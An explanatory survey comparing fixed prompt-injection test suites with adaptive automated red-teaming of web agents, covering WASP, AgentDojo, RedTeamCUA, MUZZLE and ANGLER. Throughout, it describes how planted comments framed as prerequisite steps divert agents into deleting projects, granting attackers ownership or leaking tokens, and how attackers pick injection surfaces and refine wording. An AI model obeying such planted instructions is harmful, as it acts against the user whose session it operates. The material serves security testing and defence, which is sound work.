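# Adaptive red-teaming of web agents compared with static attack suites

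## Web agents, planted instructions and two ways to test for them

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites to complete a task. Many of those pages contain text written by strangers, such as comments, reviews, listings and messages, and a stranger can plant instructions there that divert the agent from what its user asked for. Developers test for this weakness by red-teaming, which means attacking their own agent. Some run a fixed collection of attacks that is the same for every agent. Others use an automated attacker that observes how the agent behaves and changes its attack in response. An agent can do well on the fixed collection and badly against the automated attacker, so a safety score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

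### The loop and its single channel

A layer of software, the scaffold, connects the model to the browser. It captures the current page and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as clicking a particular link. The scaffold carries out the action, captures the resulting page, and repeats the cycle. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated attacks against web agents, finds this design across the field, in browser extensions, agents with their own browser, and agents that run on a provider's servers.

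Scaffolds differ in what they show the model and how long they keep it. One scaffold used in *WASP*, a fixed set of attacks on web agents (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), turns each page into a text outline with numbered elements, so that the model can ask for a click on element 20, for example. It keeps no history, so at each step the model gets only the current page, its address and the user's request. Another scaffold in the same tests sends screenshots, takes clicks as screen coordinates, and keeps the last ten screenshots along with everything the model has written so far. This difference matters to an attacker because a sentence on a page may drop out of the model's input as soon as the agent leaves that page, or may stay there for several steps.

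Suppose a user maintains a code repository and asks a web agent to answer its open issues, which are public threads where anyone can report a bug or ask for help. In one thread, a stranger has left a comment unrelated to the bug, asking for full rights over the project and claiming that this step must come before any reply. A human maintainer would delete the comment, but the agent may open the membership page and add the stranger's account.

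A web agent can mistake a stranger's comment for an instruction because the model receives it in the same run of text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and stored data differently, and a well-built query keeps them separate. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight, but David C regards these measures as additions to a technology that still doesn't separate instructions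 from data, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Evtimov and colleagues tested OpenAI models of the time that had been trained to rank web content below the user's instructions. Planted text still diverted them from the user's task in more than half of the test cases.

The website offers little protection either. The agent works in the user's logged-in session, so adding a member to the project looks like a legitimate request from the owner. Syros and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent doesn't need to get around the browser's security controls, because the user had the right to make every click the agent makes.

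*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content that a model will later retrieve, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model. In one of the paper's demonstrations, text on a web page could steer the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser while remaining invisible to the person looking at the page. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the same thing "agent hijacking" and lists code repositories among the places where it can happen. In the repository example, the stranger's comment is the payload, and the comment thread is the injection surface, a place where an attacker can put text that the agent will read.

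### The attacker's powers and the tester's

An ordinary attacker can do only what any user can on someone else's site, such as open an issue, post a comment, fill in a profile or link to a page hosted elsewhere. Evtimov and colleagues give their attacker roughly these powers. On their copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, the attacker may create issues and comments but may not alter the layout, open pop-ups or edit what other people wrote. They have good reason for this restriction, since someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's credit card number without hijacking an agent. A test that gives the attacker such powers doesn't measure the risk from strangers on an honest site.

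The attacker also works half blind. The stranger in the repository does not know whether the maintainer will ask for replies to open issues, for a summary or for a list of duplicates. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, put the attacker's problem into a formula. They had in mind agents that call tools such as email and calendars and do not drive a browser, and an attacker who wants to steal private data, but the structure carries over. Write x for the payload, u for the user's request, d for the private data, and M(u, d, x) for what the model produces when it gets all three. Let A equal 1 if that output sends the data to the attacker and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants the x that maximises

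E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ],

the average success over all the requests and data that might turn up. Nobody can compute this average, since the attacker sees neither u nor d beforehand. The practical substitute is to invent N conversations that resemble the real ones and look for the payload that fails on the smallest share of them. A payload that works only when the user phrases the request in one particular way is a poor payload, however reliably it works there.

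A tester has a private copy of the site and can run the agent on the same task a hundred times, read the complete record of each run, including the model's reasoning, check the site's database for changes, and reset the site before the next run. On a live repository, the stranger can post only a few comments, all visible to the maintainers, and usually doesn't learn why one failed.

Syros and colleagues split the attack into two stages, which makes a test that depends on reruns and records more realistic. The attacker first installs the same agent on their own machine and uses a proxy to watch the traffic between the agent and its model. The attacker then posts only the finished payload to the real site, which requires just a user account. If anyone can install the agent, a patient attacker can therefore do most of what the tester can. The rehearsal is imperfect because the victim's account,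 history and request will differ from the attacker's guesses. An attacker who has to practise on the live service also leaves traces, so David C recommends that operators log failed tool calls.

### From a fixed string to a moving attack

A fixed attack suite uses payloads and placements chosen before the test, which stay the same whatever the agent does. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target behaves. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between templates that use no feedback from the defence and procedures that rewrite the injection based on the outcome of each run. Real tests fall at several points between the two.

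The simplest test uses a single string. The tester posts one comment in the repository, runs the agent and notes what happens. An agent can easily pass for the wrong reason, because a filter that blocks one known phrase is enough. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for tool-using agents, makes this point about any specific attack, however powerful. It was designed as a framework to which other researchers would add new attacks, but many have run only the attacks that came with it, using it as a fixed suite.

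Adding payloads to a static suite improves the test, provided that the tester counts a scenario as a successful attack when any payload works. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) counts success this way. Suppose a suite has ten scenarios and two payloads, one of which works on five scenarios and the other on the remaining five. Each payload has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each scenario has a success rate of 100%. Even so, every payload in the suite was written before anyone ran the agent under test.

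A tester can also train an attack model beforehand. This is a language model that writes payloads, and it can produce new text for each scenario, with the right project name and a plausible reference to the bug. Syros and colleagues describe an earlier system of this type, AdvAgent, which learned by reinforcement (trial, score and adjustment) to write instructions into chosen fields of frozen web pages. An attack model gets feedback during training, but if it gets none during the test, it can't adjust after a failed attack. The result then depends on how closely the training target resembled the agent being tested.

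The next step is to use the result of each attempt to improve the attack. Suppose the agent ignores the stranger's comment, and the record shows that the model dismissed it as irrelevant to the bug. The attack model reads the record and rewrites the comment so that the request appears to belong to the bug report, and the tester resets the site and tries again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) find in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most attacks of this sort repeat one cycle, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the target, selects the best and updates the method for proposing more. The update may use the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human creativity.

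Sometimes a planted instruction fails because of where it is placed, however it is worded. The agent may read only the top of each thread, or be more likely to follow instructions in the issue's title than in comments. An attack that can change the injection surface as well as the text could move the payload into the title or onto a page that the issue links to. MUZZLE does this, choosing injection surfaces from what the agent looked at during an ordinary run.

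Each of these steps requires more runs of the agent. It also makes agents harder to compare, since two agents that face an adaptive attacker no longer face the same attacks. A fixed suite needs fewer runs and is repeatable, which helps a developer check whether a recent change made the agent more vulnerable.

### Why a defence can pass and still fail

Researchers learned to distrust fixed attacks from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the detection methods they tested. For one method, the defenders had altered images of handwritten digits by attacking an ordinary network, then retrained the network to put such images in a separate class. The retrained network caught 98.5% of new images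 made by attacking the ordinary network. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained network itself, it succeeded every time, and the average alteration had to grow by only about 10%.

The detector had learned to recognise the kind of altered images that one attack on one network tends to produce. Many other altered images could evade it, and an attacker who targeted the defended network found them with hardly any extra effort. Carlini and Wagner still kept the easy test as a first hurdle, because a defence that fails against an attacker who does not know it exists will also fail against one who does. Passing that test does not show that the defence would withstand an informed attacker. Likewise, failing a fixed attack suite is solid evidence that a web agent has a weakness, but an agent that passes has only been shown to resist the payloads in that suite.

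*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) accordingly called for testing every defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. An adaptive attack in this older sense doesn't need an automatic loop. A person who studies a defence and then writes a single string to beat it has made an adaptive attack, while a search program built without knowledge of the defence produces at best a weak one. By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence tested it adaptively, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

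That conclusion was too strong, at least for images. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that builds an attack for a given defence from reusable parts. Across 24 defences it matched or beat the best standard test, and for ten of them it found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples. The underlying worry still applies to automated red-teaming of web agents, because an automated attacker's failure shows only that this attacker failed on this budget. Nasr and colleagues think automated attacks fall further short for language than they did for images, because expert humans routinely outdo them.

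They also show the same pattern with injected text, though with AgentDojo's tool-using agents rather than in a browser. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to remind the model of it. This defence and a similar one cut the success rates of AgentDojo's built-in attacks to as low as 1%. A search that revised its payloads against each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. It often presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's, as the stranger in the repository did. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this trick, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

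### What the scores count

These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as "answer the open issues" with "gain full rights over the project". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the same unit and counts a success only if the agent completes the attacker's task. If a tester runs fifty scenarios once each and the attacker succeeds in six, the ASR is 12%. ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts, so it can only stay level or rise as attempts are added.

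"Reaches the goal" also needs a careful definition. The agent might open the membership page, get lost among the menus and go back to the bug reports. Evtimov and colleagues score this as a partial success, because the agent started on the attacker's task, and count a run as an end-to-end success only if the new member appears in the project. The two rates can differ widely, so a reader who mistakes one for the other could badly misjudge the agent.

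They also record whether the agent completed the user's task, which they call utility under attack. This measure is needed because an agent that stopped at the first page would get a perfect security score without completing the task. The two measures are independent. An agent can post every reply the maintainer wanted and also add the stranger to the project, and a maintainer who checks only the replies will think everything went well.

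## How fixed attack suites are built and what they score

WASP (Evtimov et al., 2025) has 84 test cases, each with a fixed starting page, user request, attacker goal and payload wording. Most other fixed suites have the same parts, but their designers made different choices, and those choices affect the scores about as much as the agent does.

### Inside WASP

The cases run on two websites that the tester hosts privately, a copy of GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. Both come from VisualWebArena, a public environment for testing web agents, and contain pages scraped from the original sites. Actions on them take effect, so an agent that follows an instruction to delete a project does delete it, but only on the tester's server.

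The user's requests are deliberately easy. On GitLab, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue or give it a thumbs-up. On the forum, the user asks it to comment on a post or upvote it. The 21 attacker goals take more work. Twelve are on GitLab, including deleting the project, making the attacker an owner, and creating an access token and sending it to the attacker's server. The other nine are on the forum, including changing the account's email address and sending another user a phishing message. Evtimov and colleagues checked that every goal was achievable on the site. Some earlier tests had set goals that no agent could carry out, and others had counted a success when the agent only printed a harmless phrase. Pairing each goal with both user requests for its site gives 42 scenarios, each run with two payload templates.

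Both templates present the attacker's goal as something the user's own request depends on. The plain-text template is an urgent notice that sends the agent to a particular page and lists what to do there. It works only if the notice is still in the model's input after the page changes, and one tested scaffold keeps no history. The other template, designed for that scaffold, is a link whose address carries the instructions after a # sign. The web server ignores that part of the address, but the scaffold shows the model the current address at every step, so the instructions stay in its input.

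The templates also name the user's request, which an attacker on a real site could only guess. Evtimov and colleagues tried a vaguer wording that refers only to "your task". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a prompt that warned it about injections, started on the attacker's goal in 50.0% of cases when the template named the request and 32.1% when it didn't. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 22.6% to 7.1%. WASP's main scores therefore apply to an attacker who has guessed the request correctly. The test also opens the page that contains the payload, so the scores don't reflect the chance that an agent would never reach it.

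A state check, a program that inspects the site after the run, determines whether the attack succeeded end to end. For partial success, a judge model (GPT-4o) reads the agent's reasoning and actions and assesses whether it was pursuing the attacker's goal. The rates below are for agents without the warning prompt.

| Model | What the scaffold shows it | Partial | End-to-end | User's task completed |
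|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | text outline | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | text outline, as the output of a tool | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | text outline | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | text outline and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| o1 | text outline, as the output of a tool | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
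| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

OpenAI's o1 started on the attacker's goal in 72 of the 84 cases and completed it in 14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started in 45 and completed 3. Each case changes a rate by 1.2 percentage points, and the end-to-end rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the plain text outline differ by only one case.

Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rates to the agents' weakness at long tasks, and call it "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user request. In nearly half the runs, its first action after reading the payload served the attacker. Later it sometimes went back to the user's request, and it often clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. In one run the agent opened the profile settings as the payload instructed, lost track of the attacker's task, then looked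 for the user's issue and couldn't find it. Even with no attack present, none of the agents completed more than 21% of a set of harder tasks.

The gap also depends on the template. The link diverted o1 in 97.6% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 9.5%, while the plain notice diverted it in 73.8% and achieved the goal in 23.8%. A tester who kept only the template with the higher diversion rate would discard the one that achieved the attacker's goal more often.

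### Shops, desktops and tool calls

The attacker has less to do in VWA-Adv, a suite now mainly of historical interest, than in WASP. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, wrote its 200 tasks for VisualWebArena's shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The attacker is a seller or poster who controls one listing and can either add text to it or alter its picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many of the goals are small, such as getting the agent to misreport a product's colour or put the attacker's item in the basket. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that their best agent could complete without an attack, and they start each run at the point where the agent meets the altered listing. An attack is therefore less likely than in WASP to fail because the agent got lost.

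The text attack succeeded against a GPT-4o agent in 40% of cases. For the picture attack, Wu and colleagues used an optimiser to find small changes to an image that would fool a captioner, a separate model that describes images to the main one. This worked in 31% of cases with GPT-4o and up to 67% with the older GPT-4V. They then added an evaluator, a model that reviews the agent's run and can trigger another try. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received an accurate caption, but rose to 36% when the false caption reached the evaluator as well as the agent. Results from a suite whose attacks never reach the evaluator would therefore have made it look like a defence.

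*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop including the browser. In its tests, an instruction on a web page can damage the user's own computer. The test environment connects a virtual machine to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install software by following advice on the forum, where a comment mixes genuine installation steps with a command that deletes a system file. The suite pairs nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals and has four variants of each pair, for a total of 864 cases. All use the same template, an urgent notice followed by a claim that the attacker's step is necessary for the task.

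In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the payload, so in the main test Liao and colleagues replayed recorded actions that took the agent there. They ran each case three times and counted a success if any run succeeded, so their rates are ASR@3. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64.4% and completed it in 42.9%. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rates, 14.1% and 7.6%, in large part because it pauses to ask a person to confirm actions. When a simulated user approved everything, it completed the attacker's goal in 30.9% of cases.

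Agents in *AgentDojo*, also from 2024, call tools for email, banking, travel and the chat service Slack rather than using a browser. The suite's data contains placeholders, for example in the body of an email, where an attack inserts its payload. The first version paired 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 cases, each with a state check. Its best-known payload is a message to the model, signed with the user's name, that describes the attacker's task as important and to be done before anything else.

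This template succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when both names were right and 23.2% when the user's name was wrong. Trying four templates on every case and counting a success if any worked added about ten percentage points. These scores are old, as is the model, but they show how much a fixed suite's result depends on a few words.

AgentDojo is still in use and has grown to over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The paper also describes a control that would help WASP distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that are unable to carry it out. AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection. If the agent can't complete the goal then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

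An agent can also stay safe from injection by ignoring every instruction it retrieves. AgentDyn, a newer suite for tool-using agents, addresses this shortcut. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses the suite to test a filter on agents' actions, describes longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignored them all would fail.

### Stored payloads in live pages

All these suites need a private copy of the site, but a company may want to test an agent that its network allows to visit only approved domains. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for this case, a proxy that sits between the agent and the web. When the agent requests an approved page, the proxy inserts a payload into the real site's response before the agent receives it, without changing the site itself.

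The payloads come from a library of 820 strings that Chen and colleagues collected from six published datasets, including WASP and AgentDojo. For each payload, the tester picks one of three disguises (a comment in the page's code, text styled to be invisible, or a plausible paragraph) and one of six places in the page, which allows 14,760 combinations in total. Many payloads ask the agent to send data to an outside address, so the tool runs a server at that address and records a success when a request arrives.

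Chen and colleagues class the tool as dynamic because it alters live pages during the test. But its payloads don't respond to the agent's actions, so in a comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks it counts as a fixed suite on realistic pages. Some of its insertion points are in the page's header or scripts, where an ordinary commenter could not write. An agent that works from screenshots would never see a comment in the code, so it would pass that test whatever its weaknesses. The server also can't detect attacks that send nothing out, such as deleting a project. Chen and colleagues describe the tool's design but report no success rates to compare with WASP's.

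### What repetition buys

The attacks in a fixed suite stay the same, so a tester can change one thing about the agent and attribute the difference in score to that change, allowing for chance. When Evtimov and colleagues added the warning prompt to the GPT-4o agent that reads text outlines, its partial rate fell from 32.1% to 16.7%. When they moved o1's operating instructions from one privileged part of the prompt to another, its partial rate fell from 85.7% to 58.3%.

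Fixed attack suites allow large comparisons. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four environments and judged them all by the same rules. WASP needs 84 agent runs, one for each case. An adaptive attacker that tried ten payloads per case would need up to 840 runs, plus an attack model to write the payloads.

Repeating the same tests on new models can show when a newer version is more vulnerable to attack than an older one. Liao and colleagues took 50 of their cases, required the agents to find the page containing the payload, and ran several generations of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's goal in 50% of cases, Claude Opus 4 in 48%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page in 15 of the 50 runs and failed to finish the attacker's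 task in another 7. Opus 4.5 rarely had either problem, so its greater capability made the attacks succeed more often. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in 25 runs and completed the attacker's goal in the other 25, which brought the rate back down to 50%. These percentages are high partly because Liao and colleagues picked the 50 cases that had worked best against earlier agents, so the trend across models is more informative than the individual rates.

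A suite with several kinds of goal also shows where an agent is weak. In the main RedTeamCUA test, no agent stole a file through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o tried in 88.3% of the forum cases. Theft succeeded in up to a third of cases through the chat service, where sending things to people is normal. Attempts to delete or alter files, which often take one command, succeeded far more often. In AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often in the Slack environment, at 92%, perhaps because the attacker there controls much of what the tools return.

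Researchers can also use a fixed suite to rule out a bad defence with little effort. Liao and colleagues ran two published tools for detecting injections, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, on the same 50 cases. The best version detected 30% of the payloads, even though they all came from one conspicuous template.

### How a suite ages

WASP's end-to-end scores have since fallen almost to zero. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran its 84 cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested each model in an ordinary agent that used only the browser and in another that could also call the two sites' APIs. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model, agent and site, no attack succeeded end to end. The exception was DeepSeek with API access on the forum, where attacks succeeded in two of 36 cases (5.6%).

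The partial rates vary much more. With only the browser, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was diverted in none of the GitLab cases and 25.0% of the forum cases, while DeepSeek was diverted in 46.0% of the GitLab cases and 50.0% of the forum cases. In their abstract, Chow and colleagues report an attack success rate of 25.5% for the browser-only agents, but this is the average of the agents' partial rates. Their rate of completed attacks was 0%.

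Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for these zeros than it was in 2025. The browser-only agents with Claude and Gemini completed 64.9% and 45.5% of ordinary GitLab tasks, while the 2025 agents completed at most 21%. The comparison is rough because the newer agents were tested on a revised version of the task collection. If lack of skill had been the only obstacle, more capable agents should have completed more attacks, as o1 did. The newer models probably notice the attack more often or abandon it partway. DeepSeek, which often started on the attacker's goal but almost never finished it, may still be failing because of its own mistakes. WASP's two rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

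A suite also can't show whether a defence helps if the undefended agent already scores zero. Chow and colleagues used WASP to test Baya, an agent that writes a complete program for the user's request before it reads any content from the site. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GitLab, the partial and end-to-end rates were both 0% for Baya, for a rival design that hides untrusted parts of the page, and for the ordinary agent with neither protection. Baya may well be safer, since a page can't add new steps to a program that already exists, but the results from these 48 cases don't show that it is.

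RedTeamCUA's template shows the same decline over a few months of model releases. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, ran it on 50 randomly chosen forum cases and counted a success only if the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task. The template succeeded in 16% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 4% on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, and none on Gemini 3.5 Flash, also released in May. Liao and colleagues found a 50% success rate for the same template on Opus 4.6. *SIR*'s choice of cases and stricter definition of success probably account for much of the difference, so only the decline within its own experiment is evidence of ageing.

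Xiong and colleagues think newer models recognise the template by its urgent tone and its commands. This could happen even if developers, who now train models to resist injections and add detectors, never used these exact sentences. The suites also share a lot of wording. Liao and colleagues took their "important message" opening from AgentDojo and VWA-Adv, WASP's plain-text notice has the same urgent style, and IPI-proxy's library includes strings from both WASP and AgentDojo. A model that has learned to ignore urgent notices about a compulsory extra step can therefore do well on several suites, so its scores provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

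An attacker that could revise its text and try up to ten times succeeded in 24% of the same 50 cases on Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The template's low scores were therefore a poor guide to how well other wording could work.

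## Finding where on a site to plant an attack

Fixed suites specify in advance where each payload goes, and some, such as WASP and RedTeamCUA, also take the agent to that spot. An attacker on a real site has to choose a spot and hope the agent reads it. MUZZLE (Syros et al., USENIX Security 2026) automates this choice. It ranks the places the agent looked at during an ordinary run and plants the payload in the most promising one.

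### What reaches the model

A payload can't work if the model never receives it. A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, and a text outline can have the same limit. In one example from Syros and colleagues, the outline of an issue page lists about a hundred elements and ends with a note that another half page lies below. A payload in a comment there would have no effect unless the agent scrolled down.

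The size of the planted content also matters. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) attacked five open vision models with subtly altered pictures. The average success rate was 62.8% when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. These figures don't apply to planted text, but they show how strongly layout can affect an agent that works from screenshots. Planted text is often limited by the number of characters a field accepts or displays.

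Trying every combination of location and wording would take too long. Suppose a task leads the agent through five pages with a hundred elements each, and the attacker has ten wordings. That makes 5,000 runs. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later adaptive attacker for web agents, reports an average of 94 seconds per run with GPT-4o. At that speed the search would take more than five days for a single attacker goal, and far longer if the attack needs text in two places.

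A tester who wrote the user's task can narrow the search by hand. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *INFUSE* for agents that work in a terminal rather than a browser. They listed the files, settings and command outputs that the legitimate task exposes to the agent, and planted payloads only there. MUZZLE gets a similar list from a recording, so it can work on a site that nobody has annotated.

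### The Zoo

The recordings and repeated attempts require a site that an agent can damage and the tester can restore. MUZZLE uses The Zoo, a simulated web with many applications on one private network. Brian Grinstead and Christoph Kerschbaumer worked on both projects. The Zoo's code page, *The Zoo* by bgrins, lists applications including a code-hosting site, a forum, classified ads, a shop, webmail, team chat and a database administration page.

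*From the Wild Web to the Zoo* describes applications that give testers full access to their stored data and always reset to the same state. After a run, the tester can check whether an account still exists and, if not, restore it for the next attempt. Traffic also passes through a proxy, which lets MUZZLE record what the agent sends to its model. Because the applications share a network, an agent can read a payload on one site and act on another. Syros and colleagues point out that VisualWebArena, the source of WASP's sites, keeps its applications separate.

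### From a practice run to a ranked list

The operator tells MUZZLE which agent to attack, what the user wants, which login details the agent has, and what the attacker's goal is. The operator can also add a state check. If the attacker's goal is to delete a repository, for example, the check is whether the repository's address returns "Not Found".

MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's task with no attack present. The proxy records every request to the agent's model and every reply. A language model then condenses this record into a list of steps, each with the action, the page element involved and the address. The list leaves out details that differ between scaffolds, so the rest of the procedure can stay the same for different agents.

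A second language model reads the list and proposes injection surfaces. For each one, it writes a description, a way of exploiting it and a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how visible the element is to the agent, what permissions someone needs to write there, and how much text fits before the site or the scaffold cuts it off. A comment box, where any registered user can write, should score well above a field that only an administrator can edit, even if the agent reads that field every time. The scores are the model's guesses, and MUZZLE keeps only the few highest-scoring surfaces.

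MUZZLE also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary task and records how the agent carries it out. If the goal is to add a collaborator, the recording shows which menus lead there, and the payload can later list steps that work on that site. AgentDojo uses the same procedure to control for capability, while MUZZLE uses it to collect instructions.

### Testing wordings on a single step

MUZZLE starts with the highest-ranked surface. A separate web agent, logged in as an ordinary user, writes a short placeholder there, which confirms that an attacker without special rights can write to that surface. The target agent then repeats the user's task, and MUZZLE looks for the first request to the model that contains the placeholder. That request shows the exact context in which the payload would appear, including the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and the rest of the page.

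An attack model then turns the recorded steps into a payload and repeatedly rewrites it using an adapted version of PAIR, a method first developed to get chatbots to break their rules. MUZZLE tests each version by substituting it for the placeholder in the saved request and sending that request to the target's model. If the model's next action departs from the user's task, MUZZLE marks that version as promising. Each test takes one call to the target's model and doesn't require running a browser or resetting the site.

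This shortcut can't show whether the agent would finish the attacker's task. WASP's low end-to-end rates showed that a promising first action is weak evidence of a completed attack. MUZZLE therefore puts the payload into the site and runs the agent on the user's task from beginning to end.

The placeholder also tests the location imperfectly, because a few characters can fit in a space too small for a paragraph. MUZZLE writes the final payload through the site's back end, which could bypass a spam filter that a real comment would have to pass.

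### Bad location or bad wording

After the full run, a judge model reads the record and classifies the attack as a success, a partial success or a failure. If the operator supplied a state check, the judge also queries the site and takes the result into account.

When an attack does not fully succeed, the judge checks whether the payload was in the text that the model received. If the payload was there and the agent ignored it, the judge attributes the failure to the wording, and MUZZLE writes a stronger or different version. If the payload was missing or cut off, the judge attributes the failure to the location, and MUZZLE moves to the next surface on the list. The loop ends when the agent completes the attacker's goal or the list runs out.

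In one example, an agent browsing classified ads read a payload that told it to change a database on another site. The agent described the change as unusual and potentially risky in its reasoning, and did not make it. The judge attributed the attack's failure to the payload's wording and recommended a more convincing reason for the request.

Syros and colleagues tested eleven pairings of a user task and an attacker goal five times each. Retries doubled the number of completed attacks in these 55 runs, from 9 after the first attempt to 18. Syros and colleagues don't report how many of the additional nine came from a new location and how many from new wording.

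The judge's rule can also identify the wrong cause of a failure. An agent might read a comment in full and dismiss it because a stranger wrote it, yet follow the same words in the issue's description. The judge would attribute the failure to the wording, although moving the text would have worked. Other failures have little to do with wording or placement. When the goal was to add a webhook that would report the repository's activity to the attacker, the payload diverted GPT-4o in most runs, but the agent never completed the long form that the site requires.

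ANGLER distinguishes more kinds of failure. Many of its attacks pair a button or link on a page the agent visits with further instructions on the page it leads to. If the agent never saw the button or link, ANGLER moves it or delays it by up to three of the agent's steps. If the agent saw it but didn't click, ANGLER changes its wording and appearance. If the agent clicked but didn't finish, ANGLER rewrites the instructions on the second page.

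Huang and colleagues also use these stages to decide which attack to run next. For each candidate, ANGLER estimates

P(success) = P(click) × P(success | click),

and runs the candidate with the highest product. It draws each estimate at random from the range that earlier results support, so that it still tries options it knows little about. A run in which the agent doesn't click changes only the first estimate, because it gives no information about the second page.

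The feedback seems to have done little to attract clicks. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of ANGLER one at a time, an agent using Qwen3-VL clicked in 39% to 41% of runs with planted page content, whichever part was missing. Overall success fell from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%, but two repeats of the complete version reached only 12.1% and 11.0%, so some of that fall may be due to chance.

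### Why replies did better than new posts

On Gitea, a code-hosting site similar to GitLab, MUZZLE's candidate locations for an attack were an issue's title, description and comments. On the forum they were a post's title, body and replies, and on the classifieds site they were a listing's title, description and replies. Comments and replies worked best on all three sites.

Any user can write a reply, and it appears in a thread the agent was going to open anyway. A new post has to attract the agent by itself. On the busy forum, the agent never saw new posts because others quickly buried them. On Gitea, creating an issue takes more effort than commenting and might draw the maintainers' attention, so MUZZLE usually commented on the first issue visible in the repository.

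Syros and colleagues do not report success rates by surface, so the size of this advantage is unknown. They write in the appendix that MUZZLE consistently ranked comments and descriptions above titles because they have more room, but in a sample of its output, the issue title scored higher (0.9) than the comment section (0.8).

The user's tasks also made replies a good place to plant an attack, because they asked the agent to open an issue, a post or a listing and respond to it. An agent that had to list duplicate issues might read only titles, in which case a payload in a comment would fail. The best surface may change with the agent's route through the site, so that route is worth tracing for each task.

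Huang and colleagues tested more conspicuous surfaces, including some that an ordinary user can't control. Their attacker can open pop-ups, add warning banners to the page and fill advertising slots. The rates below combine results from eight models.

| Surface | Agent clicked | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page content | 25.8% | 15.9% |
| Pop-up | 52.4% | 17.1% |
| Warning banner | 47.0% | 17.8% |
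| Advertisement | 34.6% | 13.9% |

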